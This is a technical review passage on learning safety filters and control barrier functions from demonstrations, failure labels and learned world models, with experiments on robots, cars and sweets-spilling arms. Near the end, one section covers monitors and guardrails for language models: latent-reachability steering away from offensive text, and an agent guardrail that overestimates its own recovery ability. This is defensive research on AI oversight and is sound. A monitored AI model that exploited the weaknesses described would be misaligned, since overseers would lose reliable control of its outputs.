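Yang and Sibai get their unsafe labels from inverse constraint learning. They know the dynamics and have a reference controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety. After inferring a constraint, they run the reference controller from random starting points, use the constraint to label the states it visits, and train a neural barrier function on those labels. The unsafe examples are therefore states the system would have reached without the constraint, rather than states at the edge of the data.

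They compared this with two ways of inventing unsafe examples: Lindemann and colleagues' boundary method, and iDBF, which tries actions the expert was unlikely to take and labels the resulting states unsafe. They also trained a barrier function on the same states with true labels. Each cell below gives the collision rate, then the success rate.

| System | Inferred labels | Boundary method | True labels |
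|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that sets its velocity | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 1.8% / 97.6% | 69.3% / 6.4% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 17.1% / 77.2% | 75.0% / 0% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The iDBF method had a collision rate of 2.8% on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor. When demonstrations lie close together, an unlikely action often leads to a state that another demonstration passed through, so the method labels the same state both safe and unsafe. The boundary method mislabelled states near the pendulum's goal. Its theory requires dense data, but the quadrotor had only 60 demonstrations.

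The last column of the table shows how the labels themselves affected collisions. On the first three systems, inferred labels did nearly as well as true ones at avoiding collisions. On the quadrotor, they led to about eleven times as many collisions as true labels. Part of this increase came from a shortcut used in training, when the program searched a coarse grid of controls instead of retraining the barrier function each time. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%.

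Controllers with their own barrier functions, rather than people, produced the demonstrations, and those barrier functions also defined the "true" labels. The method is therefore judged against the demonstrator's safe set, which can be smaller than the complement of the backward reachable set. For the pendulum, this set is an ellipse that covers a little under half of the rectangle of allowed states. A pendulum at rest at an angle of 0.12 is outside the ellipse, even though the limit is 0.15 and a small push would bring it back. The experiment shows that the method can reproduce a demonstrator's caution, including its false alarms.

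Yang and Sibai report that performance is highly sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe scores. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on validation data. If "best" means fewest collisions, someone must be able to recognise a collision, but the method was meant for cases where failure is hard to specify.

### Labels for the moments before a failure

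Recordings that include failures seem to offer better unsafe labels, but the states just before a failure pose a problem. Suppose a car hits a wall at 20 m/s, and the labels mark the impact as unsafe and everything earlier as safe. At 35 m from the wall, the safe label requires h to be positive, and the barrier condition requires a control that keeps it positive. No such control exists, because the car can no longer avoid the wall, where h must be negative. No function can therefore satisfy both labels and the barrier condition. Training with penalties hides this contradiction, because it produces a network that violates whichever requirements add the least to the loss.

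For *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025), Yu, Farrell and colleagues drove a wheeled robot by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, about 15 in successful runs and 25 in runs that ended in failure. They labelled the collision states "unsafe" and initially left the nine time steps (1.35 seconds) before each collision unlabelled. During training, a second network proposes the safest control from each unlabelled state, and a known model of the robot predicts the next state. The program labels the original state safe only if the barrier function scores the predicted state as safe and the predicted state resembles the training data.

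This passes danger backwards from the collision, much as a reachability computation does, but only within the 1.35-second window. Its reach is therefore fixed, as it is for Lipton and colleagues' fear radius. The method also treats a state as unsafe if every escape from it leads to an unfamiliar state, which adds false alarms.

Yu and colleagues tested the robot among moving pedestrians at up to 0.22 m/s. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs with their method, compared with 14 with a standard neural barrier function and 24 and 26 with two widely used navigation programs. The advantage over the standard barrier function is clear, but the two-run lead over the better navigation program could be chance. All the failures involved pedestrians moving in ways that the recordings did not contain.

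Part of the improvement came from using recorded controls differently. Earlier methods, including Robey and colleagues', require the inequality to hold for the control the demonstrator chose. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s coasts from 50 m to 42 m and then brakes fully, stopping with 2 m to spare. At 50 m, the correct function has h = 10, so with α(h) = h it may fall by at most 10 units a second, but coasting makes it fall by 20. Forcing the inequality to hold for coasting would distort h even though the driver was safe. Yu and colleagues require the inequality to hold only for the safest control their second network can find. This change matters most for human data, because people vary widely in how cautiously they respond to the same situation.

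Tayal and colleagues learn a barrier function without labeling individual states as safe or unsafe. A designer supplies a margin function ℓ that defines failure, and training propagates its values backward through recorded trajectories using the discounted rule that Fisac and colleagues introduced for critics. Tayal and colleagues argue that earlier barriers learned from fixed recordings stay too close to the data and underestimate the true safe set.

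The rule requires the best action at each step, but the recordings contain only the actions somebody took. Using those actions as they are would give the set of states from which the recorded driver stayed safe. Tayal and colleagues instead use a regression that gives more weight to better outcomes, so the estimate is closer to the best recorded action. The barrier can therefore reflect braking only as hard as the hardest in the data.

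Training needs no model of the dynamics, but the finished filter does, because it must calculate how each control changes h. In simulation, the method had substantially fewer safety violations than the existing methods it was compared with. Its proof of safety assumes that learning introduces no error.

### States outside the recordings

A safety filter changes the system's actions, so it can lead the system into states the recordings never covered. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) penalize high safety scores in such states. For each safe state in the data, their method samples random actions, predicts the resulting states with a dynamics model learned from the same data, and pushes down those states' scores.

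The labels came from fixed rules. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, a state was unsafe inside the obstacle and safe at least 3 units outside it, and training excluded the states in between. In two locomotion tasks, a state was unsafe if the robot exceeded a speed limit. These rules mark the failure set without looking ahead, which matters little for a robot that can stop at once. Tabbara and Sibai note that a method closer to dynamic programming might be needed when only the failure set is known.

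In a version of the navigation task with overhead images, a policy copied from the recordings collided in 36% of runs. An ordinary neural barrier function reduced this to 6%, and the penalised version had no collisions in 50 runs. Success fell from 98% to 68% with the ordinary barrier function and to 86% with the penalised one. In a swimming task, the ordinary barrier function raised the average cost of speeding from 1.49 to 2.34, while the penalised version lowered it to 0.59. A filter with a poor barrier function can therefore be less safe than no filter. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee for theirs.

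Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, need neither safety labels nor a record of the expert's actions. A robot learns to imitate the expert while a network tries to tell their movements apart. The network scores a step from s to s′ as

h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

which is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps, so learning to separate the two also produces a candidate barrier function. The expert's states count as safe and all of the learner's as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. It mislabels every harmless detour the learner makes, and a learner that imitates well will visit states that carry both labels.

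In a simulated room without obstacles, the learned boundary enclosed the expert's route and marked the empty floor beyond it as unsafe. In a maze, the robot's observations included nearby walls. Training varied only the positions of the horizontal walls, but the function also responded to a vertical wall added for the test. The method reduced collisions during learning compared with standard imitation, and a small real car used it to steer around obstacle layouts that were not in its training.

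## Reachability in learned models with labelled failures

With latent safety filters, people only have to recognise a failure, such as sweets spilled from a bag. This is much easier than judging when during the lift the spill became unavoidable. In the version Nakamura and colleagues introduced, people label the images in which failure has already happened, and a world model learned from recordings predicts the effect of each action. A reachability computation inside that model then finds the earlier states from which nothing can prevent the failure. The labels describe only the failure set, so the look-ahead depends entirely on the learned dynamics.

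### From labelled images to a filtered action

A world model has two main parts. An encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers, the latent, and a second network predicts how the latent changes when the robot acts. The filter is built in five steps:

1. Record the robot acting in many ways, some of which end in failure, and train the world model on the recordings.
2. Label each image as failed or not, and train a classifier ℓ that is negative on the latents of failed images and positive on the others.
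3. Start from the latent of a recorded image, try out actions inside the world model, and learn a safety value with the discounted rule from Fisac and colleagues, using ℓ as the margin. The real robot doesn't move during this step.
4. Train a backup policy alongside the value, so that it learns to choose the action with the highest value.
5. When the robot is running, predict the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is above a small threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise use the backup policy.

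Predictions become less accurate as an imagined run gets longer, so in their test with a simulated Dubins car, Nakamura and colleagues restarted each run from a recorded image after 25 steps (1.25 seconds of driving).

In that test, the critic that worked from images had almost the same F1 score as the one given the car's true position and heading. Measured against the computed set, the image critic missed fewer unsafe states (1.4% versus 5%) but raised false alarms in more of the safe ones (2.7% versus 1%). Its backup policy was slightly worse, keeping the car safe when it started from 240 of 250 recoverable points, versus 246. The simulator supplied the failure labels, so these results do not include the effect of human labelling errors.

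Nakamura and colleagues then trained a world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter flagged states from which the car could escape only by turning right. It had in effect computed the backward reachable set of a car that could not turn right.

In the task where a simulated arm lifts a block from between two others, one recorded sequence ended with the neighbouring blocks falling over at step 28. The classifier flagged only the final images, but the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Nobody can compute the true set for this task, so step 14 may not be exactly the point of no return, but the value gave a warning that the labels didn't contain.

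### An open bag of sweets

For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues recorded a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles 1,300 times. In 1,000 recordings the arm moved at random, in 150 a person picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 a person picked it up and spilled some. The team labelled the images by hand. The finished filter checked actions 15 times a second.

When a person steering the arm gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and nothing spilled. The filter slowed the person down when they slid the bag from side to side by the same end, and did not interfere when they lifted it by the open end.

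The team also tested the filter on a policy that had learned a dangerous way to lift the bag. Its training demonstrations showed people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, counting even one lost sweet as a spill. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so false alarms did not noticeably worsen its performance.

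The filter still prevented spills when the team changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but that the prediction network had not been trained on how such bags move. A latent filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model predicts, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with filters whose predictions are wrong. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes tests of the approach on a larger machine, a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

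### Gentler corrections from the same labels

A filter that switches between two policies can leave a robot stuck. If the arm has gripped the bag by the wrong end, the filter blocks the lift and switches to a backup policy whose only objective is to avoid a spill, so the bag stays on the table. A control barrier function would make the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe, and in theory a safety value function can serve as one.

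Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that the value functions in latent filters work badly for this purpose, partly because of the yes-or-no labels. The output of a classifier trained on such labels jumps at the moment of failure, so the value is nearly flat over the recoverable states and every action looks equally good until it is almost too late to prevent failure.

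They prove a limit on how steep the value can be. Suppose ℓ changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of distance between states, and one step moves two neighbouring states apart by at most a factor L_f. If γ·L_f is below 1, the steepness of V satisfies

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ·L_f) }.

A gentle ℓ therefore guarantees a gentle V. The evidence that a steep ℓ gives a steep V comes from their computed examples, because the inequality doesn't prove it. The condition is also strict. Their simulated car moves 0.1 units per step, so a small difference in heading becomes a difference in position, and L_f is about 1.05. The theorem then applies only if γ is below about 0.95.

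Their remedy needs no extra labels: while training ℓ, they penalise slopes that differ from a chosen value along straight lines between failed and safe latents. This cut the largest jump in ℓ during a single step from 1.2 to 0.17. They also draw half of the imagined runs from the task policy, because a critic trained only on the backup policy's cautious behaviour has no training on the actions it must evaluate. The filter samples thousands of actions and picks the acceptable one closest to the robot's original plan, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

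In simulation, a car that avoided collisions in 41% of runs on its own avoided them in all 100 runs with the new filter. The new filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than those of a switching filter that used the same smoothed value. Part of that difference arose because smoothing had made the switching filter's corrections larger. Compared with a switching filter that used the original value, the reduction was about 27%.

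The hardware test used the bag of Skittles again, with 60 runs for each method.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the test results can't be used to rank them on missed danger. The robot stalled without the slope penalty but usually finished with it. In the runs that still stalled, the filter's corrections had sometimes pushed the arm into positions its task policy had not learned to handle.

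### Showing the filter a picture of the failure

These filters avoid whichever failure their designers labelled before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure while the robot is in use by supplying a picture of it. For example, a robot sweeping a table will keep chocolates out of whichever area the picture shows them in.

To make this possible, they replace the failure classifier with a measure of how similar the current latent is to the latent of the user's picture. Raw latents work poorly here because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the failure. An extra network, the projector, therefore learns to turn latents into vectors whose similarity tracks something relevant, such as the distance between two positions. Conformal prediction then uses pairs of images that the user would count as the same failure to set a similarity threshold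 that captures a chosen share of such pairs. The value function takes the current latent and the latent of the failure as inputs, and training uses random recorded images as the failure.

The calibration covers the failure set but not the backward reachable set computed from it. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the safety value, which is exact only if that value is learned without error.

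They tested the filter on a Dubins car, for which they could compute the true sets. The last column gives the share of 250 recoverable starting points from which the backup policy kept the car safe.

| Method | Danger missed | False alarms | Kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state, one fixed obstacle | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| True state, any obstacle | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Images, one fixed obstacle, classifier | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
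| Images, one fixed obstacle, similarity | 8.0% | 2.8% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

Letting the user choose the failure barely reduced performance, since AnySafe did about as well as a similarity-based filter built for one obstacle. Replacing the classifier with a similarity score did more harm, roughly doubling the unsafe states missed. Without the projector, the filter missed nearly half of the unsafe states.

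Users can also adjust how close the car may come. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the same filter with failure radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

One experiment, on a real arm sweeping a table, compared AnySafe with three ordinary latent filters, each trained for a different region. Given a picture of objects lying between two of those regions, AnySafe recognised the new danger and none of the fixed filters did. But a lot of labelling was needed before a single picture could be enough. The projector needed the objects' positions in 300 recordings, and the calibration used another 4,000 labelled images. The user's picture also has to resemble images from the training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores describing the constraint in words instead.

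In one variant of AnySafe, the value function received the projector's output instead of the full latent, and the share of starting points kept safe fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. The projector had learned to compare positions, so it discarded the car's heading, which doesn't affect whether the car is touching the obstacle but does affect whether it can still avoid a collision.

### One latent, one verdict

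If an encoder maps two states to the same latent, any filter that uses the latent must treat them alike. If failure is avoidable from only one of the states, the filter is wrong about one of them, and better labels can't fix this. A painted line on a factory floor has the same limitation, because it depends on position but not speed.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated the problem with two cooking tasks. In one, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A thermal camera provided the labels, since an ordinary image shows the temperature only indirectly, through how much wax has melted. A filter that used both thermal and ordinary images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter trained and run on ordinary images left it on the hotplate in 17 of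 20.

They suggest checking for such gaps before deployment by estimating how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label. Ordinary images removed 22% of that uncertainty and thermal images removed 80%. Plain accuracy would have hidden the difference. A simple classifier using ordinary images was right 87% of the time, largely because most states were safe. When safe and unsafe states counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

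The robot could learn what to do even if the thermal camera was available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received ordinary images but had to reconstruct the thermal ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials but still couldn't time this reliably. On the thermal camera's scale, it stepped in at about 67 °C on average (standard deviation about 4 °C), while the filter with both cameras stepped in at about 71 °C (standard deviation 1.5 °C). The model had learned from the reconstruction that lifting the pan helps, but not how to determine the current temperature.

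In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Ordinary images showed a spill only once it had happened. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the image-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received touch-sensor readings made that mistake once.

Kim and colleagues then calibrated both models to let through about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, each model let the robot pour in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the model with the touch sensor allowed it in 60% of trials and the image-only model in 18%. Without touch data, the image-only model blocked more harmless pours at the same rate of missed spills.

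### Measuring the overlap

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn that cost into a number that anyone can count from labelled recordings. They call a recorded action a hazard if it leads to a collision, either directly or while the robot brakes afterwards. Real latents almost never coincide exactly, so they group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell j holds aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards,

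overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

If a filter gives one verdict per cell and must accept no hazard in the data, it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions in that cell. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

In the braking car example, distances run up to 60 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. If the latent keeps the distance but drops the speed, every fine cell below 40 m contains unsafe states, because at each of those distances some speeds are too high for the car to stop in time. Those cells hold 533 of the 933 units of recoverable area, so the overlap is 57%. Any filter that uses this latent and catches every unsafe state must refuse at least that share of the recoverable area.

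Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three ways of building a filter. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with one movable block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The first filter used the planner's latent, the second used a latent from a world model trained to predict both the safety labels and the next latent, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. The team calibrated each filter to accept 2% of hazards.

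| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The planner reached 72% of reachable goals without any filter, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision. With the filter that used a separate encoder, it reached as many goals and collided far less. The other two filters blocked so many actions that the ball often stopped short of its goal. Runs with those two filters also had fewer collisions than runs with the separate-encoder filter, so the comparison doesn't show that the separate encoder is safer.

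The filter on the planner's latent had an average miss rate of 2%, but it accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The planner's encoder gave both scenes almost identical latents, and the filter separated none of the pairs. With the separate encoder, the filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs. A person labelling the images would have had no trouble, since the block was plainly visible, but the planner's encoder discarded the block's position before the filter could use it.

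The overlap depends heavily on cell size. The team divided 96,000 recorded actions among 900 cells, or about 107 per cell, and a single hazard counts against the whole cell. With half as many cells, the separate encoder's overlap rose to 0.52–0.54, and with twice as many it fell to 0.37. If every action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution but means little by itself.

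It also doesn't fully explain the refusals. The deployed filters use a trained classifier that can give different verdicts within a cell. When that classifier received the exact state, including the block's position, it still refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder. The exact state contains all the information, so some of the separate encoder's advantage must come from arranging that information in a form that a small classifier can use easily.

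The labels assume the ball can escape only by braking, so they count a state as unsafe if the ball could steer away but not stop. This makes the reference set larger than the backward reachable set. All the results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so its 2% guarantee does not carry over to the actions a planner chooses.

### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects what comes next. Researchers can therefore treat harmful text, or the harm it causes, as the failure set and ask from which points the model can still avoid it. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to offensive replies. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models acting as agents,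 such as one driving a simulated car.

| Part of the problem | Karnik and Bansal | Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | The model's internal numbers for the latest token | An encoded text description of the situation |
| Control | A small push added to those numbers | The text the agent writes |
| Dynamics | The model's choice of next tokens | The simulated road, shop or listener |
| Source of failure labels | A classifier for offensive language | Measured outcomes, such as a collision |

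In neither case does a person label the states. People choose the classifier or define the bad outcome, and a program does the rest.

Karnik and Bansal use the activations of the language model's twentieth layer as the state. Their margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, so it is zero or negative when that probability is at least 0.5. One version of their method passes this margin backwards through recorded replies with the discounted rule. A simpler version trains the value function to predict the margin at the end of the reply.

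The paper formally defines the backward reachable set as the states from which every allowed push still leads to offensive text. But the trained value function assumes no push, so it predicts which replies will turn offensive if the model is left alone. The paper's steering results show that many of the flagged states are recoverable.

It forecasts offensive replies fairly well. On replies from Llama2-7b, the discounted version caught 98% of those that became offensive and wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones. The simpler version caught 96% and wrongly flagged 16%. However, just 14% of this model's replies to one set of test prompts were offensive, and at that rate only about 39% of the discounted version's alarms would be correct.

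Karnik and Bansal report that the discounted version warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. It usually warned earlier than the simpler version, though a monitor that flags more replies also tends to flag them earlier.

When the value drops below a threshold, their filter samples small changes to the model's internal numbers and applies the one with the highest value. They tested this on prompts that had produced offensive replies from five language models. The discounted version made between 54% and 85% of the replies acceptable, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 48% for two earlier steering methods. The same classifier supplied the training labels and judged the results, so a reader might not find the same replies acceptable. The steered replies also strayed further from their prompts, and one included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

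The classifier also limits what counts as failure. A polite reply containing false medical advice would be outside the failure set, so looking further ahead would not flag it. Karnik and Bansal say their experiments leave out harms such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm.

### Judging text by what happens next

Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring consequences. In their shopping task, an agent has to bring a cart under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total. A cart is beyond rescue if it would still cost more than $50 without its five most expensive items, even if each of the agent's messages looks sensible. Their guardrail, a small language model retrained with the discounted rule, succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The same model without this training succeeded with five, and the much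 larger GPT-4o with seven. Eight carts are too few to rank the three models reliably.

The driving task gives better evidence. The guardrail reads a description of the road and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. It reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller trained on the true state and 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training.

The guardrail's ability to recognise danger is harder to judge. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.99 when compared with the true-state controller's, but it had rated as safe 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates how well it can recover. The F1 score doesn't measure this, because it compares the guardrail's verdicts with those of a controller that is better at recovering, not with the results of the guardrail's own recovery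 policy.

They also trained a conventional guardrail on labels that marked an action as unsafe only if it caused a collision at the next step. These labels describe the failure set with no look-ahead, and the alarm often came too late for any recovery policy to help. Pairing the guardrail with a recovery policy that drove almost as well as the true-state controller barely improved the results. Stopping the agent at each alarm produced the fewest recorded failures, but only because the simulation ended there, whereas a real car would keep moving.

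In the last experiment, the guardrail could only give advice, and another language model played the driver who decided whether to follow it. The guardrail was given the correct manoeuvre and had to persuade the driver to carry it out. After training, it succeeded in 85% of runs with an ordinary driver, up from 82%, and in 53% with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, up from 43%. The car and the road were the same for both drivers, so the guardrail's control authority depended on how willing the driver was to listen, and a state that is recoverable with one driver may be unrecoverable with the other.

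Training on consequences requires a simulator that reports them reliably. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas where people want to use agents don't have one.

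## What happens when the dynamics change

Ice on the road, a heavy load on a robot arm, or a driver who ignores a guardrail's advice changes which states are recoverable, and therefore the backward reachable set, without changing the failure set. A label that includes the right margin for one surface, load or body can therefore be wrong for another.

### The same wall with weaker brakes

Suppose ice cuts the braking car's maximum deceleration from 5 m/s² to 1.25 m/s². The wall is in the same place and hitting it is still the only failure, but the boundary of the backward reachable set moves. Its distance from the wall grows from v²/10 to v²/2.5, a factor of four at every speed. At 20 m/s, it grows from 40 m to 160 m.

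The 40 m buffer used to cover every speed up to 20 m/s. On ice it covers only speeds up to 10 m/s, because 10²/2.5 = 40. The unsafe area between 0 and 20 m/s grows to 20³/7.5 ≈ 1,067 units. The buffer covers 133 of those units below 10 m/s and 400 above, so it misses half.

| Maximum braking | Boundary at 20 m/s | Highest speed the 40 m buffer covers | Danger missed | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
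| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 20 m/s | 0% | 67% |
| 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 14 m/s | 21% | 47% |
| 1.25 m/s² | 160 m | 10 m/s | 50% | 33% |

On ice, the buffer gives fewer false alarms, but a driver who reaches the line at 20 m/s and brakes fully now hits the wall at 17 m/s. Tracking only false alarms would miss this. The two-second rule, which exactly matched the stopping distance at 20 m/s, now matches it at 5 m/s and is too short at every higher speed.

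Extra load has a similar effect. With a fixed braking force, doubling the car's mass halves its deceleration and doubles its stopping distance. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025), which trains legged robots to move quickly without collisions, separates the two sets in its equations. The function that defines failure depends only on the robot's state, while the value function also depends on the payload, the friction and any shift in the centre of mass.

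### Judging grip from the driver's seat

People could correct their labels if they noticed how slippery the road was, but drivers often misjudge this. In *Driver assessment of road weather conditions and road weather information*, Sihvola (2009) compared the judgements of 308 drivers in Finland with readings from automatic road weather stations near the interview sites. About half the drivers called the surface slippery or very slippery, and about half called it non-slippery or almost non-slippery. Their answers did not depend on the station's measurements. When the station recorded a slippery road, one driver in three called it almost non-slippery, and a few said it wasn't slippery at all.

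These drivers had time to feel the road before the interview, since 95% had driven more than 20 km. A station measures only a small patch of road, so some drivers who disagreed with it may have been right about the rest of their route. Sihvola is therefore more worried about drivers who missed ice that the station detected than about drivers who reported ice that it did not detect.

Police radar showed drivers travelling 4 km/h slower when the forecast was poor than when it was normal. At 80 km/h, that shortens the stopping distance by about 10%, which makes up for losing a tenth of the car's braking. A driver would have to halve their speed to make up for losing three quarters of the braking. In poor conditions, drivers who had received road weather information drove 5 km/h slower than those who had not, but people who worry about safety may be more likely to check the forecast as well as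 to drive slowly.

Simulator experiments suggest that drivers judge grip mainly by how the road looks. They slow down on stretches that look icy, but on icy stretches that look dry they slow down only if a warning system alerts them. In another simulator, drivers went slower in every winter scene than in the summer one, but their speed did not differ significantly between winter scenes with different friction. A person who labels danger from video would have the same trouble judging grip and could not even feel the wheels slip.

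### Moving a learned set to another machine

Safe demonstrations can at best reveal the backward reachable set of the machine the demonstrator used. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri and colleagues work out what happens when that set is applied to a different machine. They consider machines that share the same state but differ in control authority. The most agile machine's backward reachable set is just the failure set, and each machine's set contains those of all more agile machines.

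An unsafe set learned on a sluggish machine makes an agile one too cautious. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² uses the set learned on a car that can brake at only 1.25 m/s². At 20 m/s, it has to start slowing 160 m from a wall and takes 16 seconds to stop. Without that restriction, it could hold its speed until it was 40 m from the wall and stop 10 seconds after passing the 160 m mark. The learned set can also leave a planner with no solution. If the car starts 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it is already in the forbidden region, although it could stop with 60 m to spare.

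A set learned on a very agile machine is only the failure set, but Qadri and colleagues show that this is enough for a planner that looks ahead. If the planner simulates the whole trip with weak brakes and rejects any plan that ends in a collision, it will start braking at least 160 m from the wall, because braking any later would cause a crash. A safety filter that acts only at the edge of its set doesn't plan ahead, so with the failure set alone it would let the car drive right up to the wall. If its set were learned on 5 m/s² brakes, it would step in 40 m from the wall, 120 m too late.

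Qadri and colleagues also say that a set learned on a moderately agile machine makes a sluggish one too cautious. Their argument shows only that the states the sluggish machine must then avoid include its own backward reachable set. Under their assumption that the sets are nested, those states are exactly its own backward reachable set. From any recoverable state, the sluggish machine has a policy that never enters this set, and so never enters the moderate machine's smaller set either. The inherited rule therefore gives it no additional states to avoid. For example, a car with 1.25 m/s² brakes that starts slowing at 160 m never comes closer to the wall than v²/10, the boundary of the moderate car's set.

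Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a set from each, and keeping only the states that appear in every set. Engineers could then compute the right margin for any new machine. They have not tested the idea, and how well it works depends on the choice of machines. For cars that differ only in their brakes, the intersection is the set of the car with the strongest brakes. Machines that escape in different ways would help more. A car that can only turn left and one that can only turn right have different doomed states, and the intersection removes every state from which either could escape.

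Intersecting the learned sets also removes false alarms caused by gaps in one machine's demonstrations, but the intersection leaves out every dangerous state that any one of the sets leaves out. If each of five sets independently leaves out 5% of the true failure set, the intersection leaves out about 23%.

### What has to be redone

The remedies differ in how much work people have to repeat and in how much someone has to know about the new dynamics.

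| Remedy | New human labels | New computation | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label again | Yes | Refit the classifier or constraint | People must know how the machine now moves |
| Recompute the set | None, if the failure set is labelled separately | The whole set | An updated model or simulator |
| Make friction or load an input to the set | None | One larger computation in advance | The current friction or load |
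| Update the old set while running | None | Repeated updates | The new limits on control and disturbance |
| Widen the margin when predictions fail | None | A small search at each step | None in advance, but the error must show up in time |

Labelling again is the only option when the original labels mixed the failure with a safety margin and nobody can separate the two, as with stop-button data, drawn zones and most safe demonstrations. The new labels may be no better than the ratings from Sihvola's drivers unless people first practise on the new surface.

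If people labelled only the failures, their labels remain valid when the dynamics change, and a computer can recompute the backward reachable set from them. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024) does this with a simulator, without needing the equations of the dynamics. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation depends on the dynamics only through the fastest rate at which some control can raise the value. The method therefore runs the simulator for one very short step under different controls, divides each change in state by the length of the step, and picks the control that raises the value most. For many machines, the control enters the dynamics linearly and has fixed limits, so testing the extreme controls is enough. The braking car needs only one step with no braking and one with full braking.

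Chilakamarri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bicycle-like robot, a car with slipping wheels and a four-legged robot. For the bicycle-like robot, the general version took about 5 minutes to collect data and 20 minutes to train the network that estimates this rate. When the surface changes, an engineer can update the simulator and run the method again, but the result can only be as accurate as the updated simulator.

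Engineers who retrain a safety critic also have to revisit its settings. With a discount factor of 0.99, the braking car's yes-or-no critic detects crashes only up to 68 steps ahead, which was enough at 20 m/s with the old brakes. On ice, full braking can delay the crash by almost 160 steps, so even a critic trained perfectly on icy roads would put the boundary at about 107 m instead of 160 m.

### A set that takes friction as an input
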